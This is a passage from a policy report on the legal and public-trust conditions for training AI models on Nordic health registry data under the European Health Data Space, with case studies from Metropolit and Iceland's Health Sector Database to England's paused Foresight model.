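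National law could help, since countries may set rules on reusing data that a project has corrected or enriched. Lehväslaiho and colleagues recommend that countries consider laws for storing and reusing such datasets, but they are referring to cleaned and linked data, not models. Another possibility is to treat a model as anonymous only for a particular recipient, such as a hospital, as Brinkmann and colleagues describe for data about individuals. The permit would have to forbid the recipient from passing the data on and might also have to restrict their use.

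At the user's request, the access body can store the formula that created a dataset after deleting the dataset itself. This provision would make it easier to rebuild a training set and retest an old model, provided that the registries keep their old versions. Access bodies would do well to require storage of the formula whenever they release a model, instead of waiting for the developers to ask.

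Even anonymous data may be restricted. The lawmakers accept in recital 92 that anonymisation leaves some risk, particularly for rare diseases, which they define as those affecting at most 5 people in 10,000. In Denmark that is up to 3,000 people per disease. The Commission can set special conditions for sending such data outside the EU, and these might apply to a model that covers rare diseases. A team could then be unable to post a legally anonymous model on a public website.

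### Which Nordic records are inside

The regulation covers most of the Nordic health registries, but a life-course model also needs records from outside the health system.

| Record about Kirsten | Position under the EHDS |
|---|---|
| Hospital diagnoses and prescriptions | Inside from 2029 |
| Cancer and cause-of-death registers | Inside from 2029 |
| Genetic data | Inside from 2031, and countries may add stricter safeguards |
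| Income or education recorded by a health body as an influence on health | Inside from 2031 |
| Tax, employment and school records at other authorities | Probably outside, unless a country adds them |

The last two rows are the hardest to separate. Article 51 includes "socioeconomic, environmental and behavioural determinants of health", which certainly include income. But the duty to share falls mainly on organisations in health and care, and the effect of poverty on health does not make a tax agency one of them. Countries may add further categories under national law.

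A team can also bring its own datasets into the secure environment if it describes them in the application. Schlünder and colleagues add that the permit must explicitly authorise any combination with data from elsewhere. A team building a successor to life2vec would therefore need an EHDS permit for the diagnoses and separate permission from Statistics Denmark for the jobs and incomes. Statistics Denmark would also have to let its microdata move to another environment, or the health data would have to move to an approved environment at Statistics Denmark. The new procedure will therefore help teams building models like Delphi-2M, which need little beyond diagnoses, more than teams building models like life2vec, which also need data on jobs and incomes.

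The regulation binds Denmark, Finland and Sweden as EU members. EU regulations apply in Norway and Iceland only after being added to the European Economic Area agreement, as the GDPR was in 2018. Norway is taking part in the preparations, and a member of the Norwegian Institute of Public Health helped write the technical specification. From 2035, countries outside the system can also connect to it if they give EU users equivalent access to their own data and pass a compliance check. Norway has some of the best registries in Europe, and relying on this route would delay its joining a Nordic project.

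Common rules could help with federated learning, which has so far required separate national permits. Lehväslaiho and colleagues propose that a single permit should cover all the data in a federated project, with approval from each access body involved. Model updates would travel only between trusted environments, because nobody can guarantee that they are anonymous, and the team would receive the final model after a risk assessment. The regulation does not oblige any access body to offer this service, so the Nordic countries would have to decide to build it.

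### Easier access, and for whom

The EHDS could make training easier by naming it as a permitted purpose, offering a single application and setting deadlines. It could also make training safer by requiring review before download, imposing heavy fines and banning the uses people fear most. For the Nordic countries, the safety argument is stronger than the argument about ease, because they already let researchers link registries.

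The main objection on the other side is to access by companies. Any person or organisation can apply, and the Commission has confirmed that pharmaceutical companies will be able to request data for research, according to Citeline's *EU Explains New Health Data Space Rules As Framework Becomes ‘A Reality’*. Companies have to follow the same rules as universities, including a duty to publish their results, normally within 18 months. Fees must be in proportion to the cost of making the data available, so a company could pay for a few months of officials' time, train a profitable model on the records of six million Danes and owe the health service nothing more. People who are content for a university to use their records may not accept this, and they cannot refuse companies alone if the opt-out covers both.

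The risk of delay is harder to judge because a wait of eight to 14 months, or longer for a difficult dataset, would be an improvement for some cross-border projects and a step back for a Danish team with a simple request. Deadlines will also do little to prevent delay if access bodies lack staff, and models will need more expert attention than tables. The draft guideline will not save these bodies much work yet. *TEHDAS2 public consultation on Draft guideline for Health Data Access Bodies* (2025), a response from the MRCT Center, an academic policy centre, states that the effect of AI on anonymisation needs further attention. The European doctors' organisation CPME (2025) rated the draft very low on how easily doctors could understand it. It also asked for an analysis of the Digital Omnibus, a package that would amend the GDPR and so might change which data count as personal before the EHDS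 procedure has begun.

If the new procedure turns out to be slow, Nordic teams can keep applying through national routes. Their projects would then avoid the delay, but they would not be subject to the opt-out or the review before download. Denmark, Finland and Sweden could apply both safeguards to every project that trains a model on health records, whichever route the team uses.

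## How public trust has been kept and lost

Registry research without consent depends on public tolerance as well as on statutes, because a parliament can withdraw its permission. Most people in the Nordic countries trust the institutions that hold their records, but that trust has sometimes disappeared within weeks, and usually not because of a leak. In the four Nordic cases below, and in the English project that most resembles a Nordic foundation model, the trouble began when people learned of a use they had not known about or had not agreed to.

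### What surveys show

Belfrage, Helgesson and Lynøe (2022), in *Trust and digital privacy in healthcare*, surveyed a sample of the Swedish population. About four in five respondents had high trust in the health service's ability to protect their data, but more than nine in ten thought it important to be asked before anyone used the data for something other than their care. The most common reason was wanting to know what was happening to the data, followed by wanting a say in it. People in poor health, who have the longest and most recognisable records, trusted the system less than people in good health.

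An experiment in Sweden, Norway, Iceland and the United Kingdom suggests that people would accept less than individual consent, although the earlier answers seem to support it. For *Preferences of the Public for Sharing Health Data* (2021), Viberg Johansson and colleagues described invented situations in which someone shared health data, and asked whether each was acceptable. The situations differed in details such as who would use the data, for what purpose, and whether people would be told. The analysis used 1,967 of 5,199 questionnaires.

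Being told about the sharing mattered most to respondents. They also preferred being able to opt out to being asked for consent in advance. The predicted share who would accept data sharing ranged from 14% for the least popular combination of features to 85% for the most popular. A politician could therefore cite the same results to claim that Northern Europeans overwhelmingly support data sharing or overwhelmingly reject it. Opinions also differed between countries, particularly on the value of independent review and on which purposes were acceptable.

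Question wording matters just as much for commercial use. *The One-Way Mirror*, a British survey of about 2,000 adults that Ipsos MORI carried out for the Wellcome Trust in 2016, found that 61% would rather let companies use health data than lose the research, while 25% would rather lose the research. That question mentioned a benefit of sharing the data. In response to a differently worded question, 17% did not want companies to have the data under any circumstances.

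These studies concern sharing data, not training models. Someone who accepts "research" may be imagining a table of infection rates, and might not accept a model that a hospital or software company uses for years. To ask about this honestly, researchers would have to tell people that the model might retain traces of their records, that these traces are hard to remove, and who could run the model. Support would probably fall, but nobody can know by how much without asking.

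People can also trust an institution highly while knowing very little about it. The philosopher Onora O'Neill argues that we should aim for trust in those who deserve it rather than for more trust, and that this requires evidence people can check. A Dane who has never heard of the microdata scheme at Statistics Denmark may trust the office completely, but only out of general confidence in the state. That trust hasn't been tested against the details of the scheme, which news coverage could quickly make widely known.

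### Sweden: Project Metropolit

In February 1986, the Swedish newspaper *Dagens Nyheter* reported on Project Metropolit. Sociologists at Stockholm University had been following all 15,117 people who were born in 1953 and lived in the Stockholm area in 1963. Researchers later matched the study's records again without names.

The children had filled in a questionnaire at school in 1966, and many of their mothers gave interviews two years later. Over the next two decades the researchers added official records, including records on hospital care, welfare payments and crimes. Few of the participants, by then in their early thirties, knew they were in a study.

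The project was legal, and Sweden's data protection authority had licensed it. Nobody showed that the researchers had misused or leaked anything, but participants objected to having been followed in secret, and many demanded to see their files or have them destroyed. The researchers removed the identifiers that year, which ended the updates. The story about the secret study also led more people to refuse Statistics Sweden's own surveys, although that office did not run the study.

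Swedish registry research recovered, and researchers rebuilt the Metropolit study and have published a great deal from it with the approval of ethics committees. But the case is an awkward example of regained trust. The authorities had calmed the public by anonymizing the records, and the matching later used to rebuild the study showed that the records were not in fact anonymous.

### Iceland: the Health Sector Database

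In December 1998, after months of public debate, Iceland's parliament passed an act that allowed a private licensee to collect the whole population's health records in one database. deCODE genetics, the company that had proposed the idea, received an exclusive twelve-year licence in January 2000. It hoped to combine the records with family trees and genetic data and sell access to drug companies.

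The act presumed consent. People could opt out, but could not have information removed once it was in the database. More than 20,000 people, about 7% of the population, opted out. The Icelandic Medical Association opposed the plan, and a group of scientists and doctors called Mannvernd campaigned against it. Some doctors said they would not hand over records unless their patients agreed.

A student, Ragnhildur Guðmundsdóttir, then asked the authorities to keep her dead father's records out of the database. They refused, because the act gave her no right to decide for him. In November 2003 the Supreme Court ruled in her favour. It held that she had an interest of her own, since people could infer facts about her from her father's hereditary conditions. It also held that the act's safeguards were too vague to protect privacy as the constitution required. DeCODE never built the database.

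The company continued its genetic research by asking volunteers for written consent, and more than half of Iceland's adults have since taken part. This is good evidence that Icelanders had not turned against genetics, or even against deCODE. The volunteers presumably included some people who had refused to let the state hand over their medical records.

### Denmark: the general practice database

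The Danish General Practice Database (DAMD) began as a way for family doctors to compare their treatment of chronic diseases with that of colleagues, using data collected by software in their clinics. The authorities had approved it as a quality database for a few such diseases, but the software collected diagnosis codes, prescriptions and test results for nearly everyone who saw a family doctor, whatever the reason for the visit.

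Doctors were on both sides of this dispute. Their organisation had helped to set up the database, and their collective agreement with the regions required them to install the software. Other family doctors discovered how much data it collected, founded a patient data association and took the story to journalists. In 2014 the health authorities concluded that most of the collection had no legal basis, and it stopped. The National Archives then wanted to preserve a copy, which caused a second dispute because patients had just learned that the state held their data illegally. The region responsible for the database deleted the illegally collected data in 2015.

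When DAMD collapsed, patients also lost the lawful part of the system, which had helped doctors see which of their diabetes patients were overdue for a check. For years afterwards, Denmark had no national source of family doctors' diagnoses. The collapse is part of the reason models trained on Danish hospital records miss conditions that never need hospital care.

### Norway: the grocery receipts

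Statistics Norway wanted better figures on what households buy and eat. In 2022 the broadcaster NRK reported that the office had ordered the large supermarket chains to hand over all their receipts, and the payment company Nets to hand over card transactions. Receipts have no names, but a receipt and a card payment with the same shop, time and amount usually belong to the same purchase. The payment can be linked to a bank account, the account to an identity number, and the number to a household through the population register. The office expected to link more than 70% of grocery purchases this way.

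The statistics agency's legal position looked strong, since the Statistics Act lets it demand data from companies, and it promised to publish only statistics. But in 2023 the data protection authority prohibited the collection. It found that the act's general wording could not justify something so intrusive, and that the benefit to the statistics did not outweigh the intrusion.

The objection was to the scale and intimacy of the data. Norwegians already let the same office hold records of their incomes, addresses and schooling, but a list of everything they bought, including every can of beer and pregnancy test, seems to have been more than they would accept. The authority stopped the plan before any receipts arrived, so there was nothing to delete, and the office could go on asking a sample of households what they bought.

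### Foresight: a model of 57 million people

Foresight was the kind of model that Nordic teams now want to build. Researchers at University College London and King's College London trained it on the records of about 57 million people in England to predict the next event in a patient's history. According to NHS England's *Foresight AI case study*, the data covered November 2018 to December 2023 and held more than 10 billion events of over 40,000 types, or around 175 events per person. *NHS England pauses AI project fed health data of 57m patients* (Ball, 2025) reported that the model used Llama 2, an open model from Meta.

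The technical arrangements were careful. The model was trained entirely within the health service's secure environment and stayed there. Amazon Web Services and Databricks supplied computing power but could not see the data or the model. The launch announcement of May 2025, NIHR UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *Groundbreaking AI trained on de-identified patient data to predict healthcare needs*, said that "personal information has been stripped away" and that members of the public had helped to approve the research. It also said that the model was then limited to Covid-related research and that the team was exploring how to widen its scope.

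Early in the pandemic, family doctors in England, who are legally responsible for their patients' records, agreed that the health service could collect coded records for Covid purposes only. HSJ's *Major AI project paused over patient data concerns* (2025) reports that the doctors' joint IT committee, which represents the British Medical Association and the Royal College of General Practitioners, wrote to NHS England that it was "very surprised and extremely concerned" to learn of the AI project. The committee asked NHS England to stop processing the data and to refer itself to the Information Commissioner, the UK's data protection regulator.

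In Pulse's *NHS England pauses 'ground-breaking' AI project following GP data concerns*, the BMA's David Wrigley said that patients shouldn't have to worry about what they tell their doctor being "fed to AI models" without full safeguards. Kamila Hawthorne, the College's chair, said that losing patients' trust would undermine any advances in AI (RCGP, 2025). One reader commenting below the Pulse article saw only "monopolists trying to protect their monopoly". Doctors' organisations do have an interest in keeping control of the records, but this doesn't settle whether they were right about the agreement.

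NHS England paused the project on 29 May 2025, and the news came out in early June.

### Who had approved it

NHS England said in its defence that the doctors' advisory group had reviewed the data sharing agreement, according to Digital Health's *AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern* (2025). A health minister, Merron (2025), told Parliament in *Medical Records* that the doctors' group had advised on the agreement in June 2020 and July 2021, and that an independent data advisory group had reviewed it repeatedly until November 2022. Neither group looked at individual projects such as Foresight.

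The agreement left those to a board run by the research consortium. In a second answer, *NHS*, Merron (2025) added that a project could go ahead only if the health service's representative on that board also approved it. So the health service did have a veto, which its representative evidently chose not to use. Foresight was one of 71 projects on the list Merron gave Parliament, under the title "a generative artificial intelligence model of patient trajectories across the COVID-19 pandemic".

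Most of the other titles describe ordinary epidemiology, such as vaccination and blood clots, or diabetes after infection. A board used to approving such studies had to decide whether a general model of everyone's health was Covid research because its training data covered the pandemic. The model could formally qualify. But the launch announcement mentioned heart attacks, rare conditions and planning for the whole health service, and a family doctor who read it would reasonably conclude that Covid was the justification for the model rather than its aim.

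The campaign group medConfidential complained to the Information Commissioner in July. Its *Did HDRUK and NHS England satisfy their Data Protection Act obligations* (2025) pointed out that NHS England's public register of data uses had an entry for the wider programme but none for the project. The consortium described the project on its own website, where few people would have known to look. The complaint is polemical, and it overstates its case when it says that the independent group did not support the majority of the consortium's pending projects when it finally examined them. The minutes of 12 June, in NHS England's *Advisory Group for Data (AGD)* (2025), show that the group supported four of the eight. Most members opposed the other four because Covid was not central enough or the purpose was too broad.

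Half is still a poor result for projects that the consortium's board had been prepared to run. It suggests that the term "Covid research" was stretched habitually, not just once for an exciting model. The group also advised those responsible for the data to find out how people would use such models after a project ends, which the original agreement had evidently not covered.

### Was it personal data?

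The data were only pseudonymised, but NHS England also argued that they were anonymous, and a spokesperson quoted by DESIblitz said that the GDPR "would therefore not apply". MedConfidential gives the example of a woman who has had three children. Her record still contains the dates of her deliveries, and almost certainly no one else has the same combination of dates.

A rough calculation supports this. About 1,600 women give birth in England on a given day. If their next deliveries are spread over 1,000 days, only one or two of them will also share the second date. A third date will nearly always leave one woman, and her friends know all three of her children's birthdays.

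The claim that the data were anonymous affected which opt-outs were honoured. DESIblitz reports that people who had told their family doctor not to share their records were left out, but that other opt-outs did not apply because the data were "de-identified". Someone who had used the national opt-out, thinking that it covered research, could still have had their records used to train the model.

As far as anyone knows, no patient's data leaked. MedConfidential itself accepted in July 2025 that the model was in a locked folder inside the secure environment and that the project could have been done safely through the agreed process. One expert quoted by the Science Media Centre called privacy in such models an "unsolved scientific problem" and wanted them kept under the health service's control, as this one was.

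### What has happened since

NHS England's data protection officer began a review. The 5 June minutes, NHS England's *Advisory Group for Data (AGD)* (2025), record that the researchers had already been told not to start new projects under the agreement, and that NHS England promised to make such projects more visible. In August the advisory group heard an update on Foresight in a confidential session, according to NHS England's *AGD minutes* (2025). ICO's *IC-421499-H9Y4* (2025) shows that in September the Information Commissioner's office released only part of its correspondence with NHS England about the model.

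The project's official page, last edited in July 2025, describes it as paused. NHS England does not appear to have published the review's findings or announced a restart. Handling the aftermath in private was a mistake, whatever the review found. If the review cleared the project, the public can't know why, and if it didn't, other teams can't learn from the findings.

Meanwhile, the government moved to loosen the limit that had caused the dispute. In November 2025 it was planning a formal direction to open pandemic records to research unrelated to Covid, despite doctors' concerns, according to a Digital Health report carried by MediFormatica's *joint GP IT committee*. Unlike Foresight, the direction, titled "GP Data for Consented Research", concerns volunteers who have joined studies such as UK Biobank. medConfidential (2025) predicts that the government will later extend it to people who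 never consented, and the campaigners could cite Foresight as a reason to expect this.

### What the cases have in common

| Case | What people knew or had been promised | Role of companies | Known leak | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metropolit | A school survey, with no mention of decades of added records | None | No | Identifiers removed in 1986 |
| Health Sector Database | Doctors kept records in order to treat patients | Exclusive licence to run the database | No | Never built |
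| DAMD | Quality control for a few chronic diseases | None of importance | No | Illegal data deleted in 2015 |
| Norwegian receipts | A receipt was between the shop and the customer | Shops and a payment firm had to supply data | No | Prohibited in 2023 |
| Foresight | Family doctors' data were for Covid purposes only | Computing power, without access to data | No | Paused in May 2025 |

A changed purpose appears in every row, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because all registry research changes the purpose of the records and thousands of studies have done so without a scandal. Life2vec used the job and hospital records of millions of Danes who had not been asked, and newspapers around the world called it a death calculator, yet nobody halted it. This seems to be because Danes had some reason to expect research on registries, through a channel that had existed for decades. In three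 of the five cases, by contrast, the new use violated a fairly specific expectation that the data would be used only for a single survey, a few diseases or a pandemic.

Commercial involvement made the loss of trust much worse in Iceland, where a company would have controlled the data. Companies had little or no role in the Swedish and Danish cases, so excluding them does not guarantee trust. Secrecy better explains the loss of trust in Metropolit, but it explains Iceland's case poorly, because the whole country had debated the database before the vote and that openness let opponents organise.

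Professionals were bypassed in all three medical cases. Doctors can do more than patients to stop a project, because they hold the records, read the trade press, and are trusted on confidentiality. In Denmark and England, their representatives had made an agreement, but individual doctors or committees later discovered that it was being used for more than they had understood. One of these agreements, signed in 2020, was not much use by 2025.

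None of the five disputes began with a data leak. UK Biobank, by contrast, has had its volunteers' data exposed repeatedly. Security and trust are therefore partly separate problems. A team that answers every worry by describing its secure environment, as Foresight's defenders did throughout June 2025, may not be addressing people's actual concerns.

All five cases are failures, which limits what can be concluded from them. Finding out whether a factor causes distrust would require counting how often it also appears in projects that went smoothly, and newspapers rarely cover those.

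Carter, Laurie and Dixon-Woods offered a more general explanation in *The social licence for research* (2015), an analysis of care.data, an earlier English plan to collect family doctors' records that NHS England eventually abandoned. They argue that besides legal authority, a project needs a social licence, meaning that the public accepts it as something this institution may do with these data. The idea fits Metropolit, which had a permit, and the Norwegian receipts, which seemed to have a statute. Its weakness is that a social licence is easiest to identify after it has been lost, so an official assessing a new application can't look up whether the project has one.

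### What seems to preserve trust

**Visible benefit** is the measure researchers mention most, but the evidence for it is rather weak. In surveys, people favour uses that serve the common good. But Foresight was launched with promises of earlier diagnoses and lives saved, and with the support of two cabinet ministers, and the family doctors were still not placated. Promising benefits before a project has results may even raise suspicion. A finished study that changed treatment would be more persuasive, but it would come too late for a project that needs permission now.

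Public lists of projects ought to help, since respondents in the four-country experiment cared most about being told. But the Foresight consortium had a list, which the health service received every quarter, and the project still surprised the doctors' committee. A useful list would be where people have been told to look, and would make clear that a project trains a model, what the model is for and whether it might leave the secure environment. It would also need to reach the people most likely to object before training starts. This would delay the researchers somewhat and might lead to an argument, but they could still change the design at that stage.

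People support opt-outs in surveys, but few use them when there is no controversy. In 2021, the health service in England gave only weeks' notice of a new collection of family doctors' records. More than a million people opted out in June alone, and the government shelved the plan. This can be seen as a failure of the opt-out, because it damaged the data, but it was also the only way for those people to express their distrust. Without it, their opposition would have taken another form. In Iceland, a database whose other safeguards were weak failed even though living people could opt out.

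An opt-out that doesn't do what people think may be worse than none. England's National Data Guardian, an independent adviser on patient data, wrote that because of its exemptions the national opt-out "no longer reflects what many believe it offers", and that this could undermine trust (quoted in medConfidential's bulletin). The exemption for de-identified data is the one that matters for AI, since it can cover almost any model. NHS England's *Advisory Group for Data (AGD)* (2026) reports that staff told the group in June 2026 that objections rise significantly when a project has not involved the public adequately, though they called the evidence anecdotal. Researchers could test this properly by comparing monthly opt-out figures with a list of announcements.

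There is somewhat better evidence for asking the professionals. OpenSAFELY is another English system for research on family doctors' records, in which researchers send in their programs and never browse the records themselves. It too began with Covid research, but its expansion beyond Covid required each practice to activate the wider service rather than relying on the old agreement. By January 2026 more than 80% had agreed, according to OpenSAFELY (2026). This is the nearest thing to a controlled comparison with Foresight, since both involve the same country, the same doctors and the same kind of data. But *Pulse* had reported that NHS England would instruct practices to make the data available, so some may have agreed without enthusiasm. OpenSAFELY's design also exposes less data, and practices were not being asked to let a model be trained on everyone's records.

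Sanctions seem to have done little to keep public trust. Denmark's rules for suspending whole institutions probably make researchers more careful, but the institutions themselves had approved what the public disliked. Unpunished rule-breaking by researchers was not the problem in any of the five cases. A stronger safeguard against such approvals is an outside body that can say no, as Norway's data protection authority did before any receipts were handed over. The English advisory group could only give advice, and nobody asked for it until Foresight had been trained.
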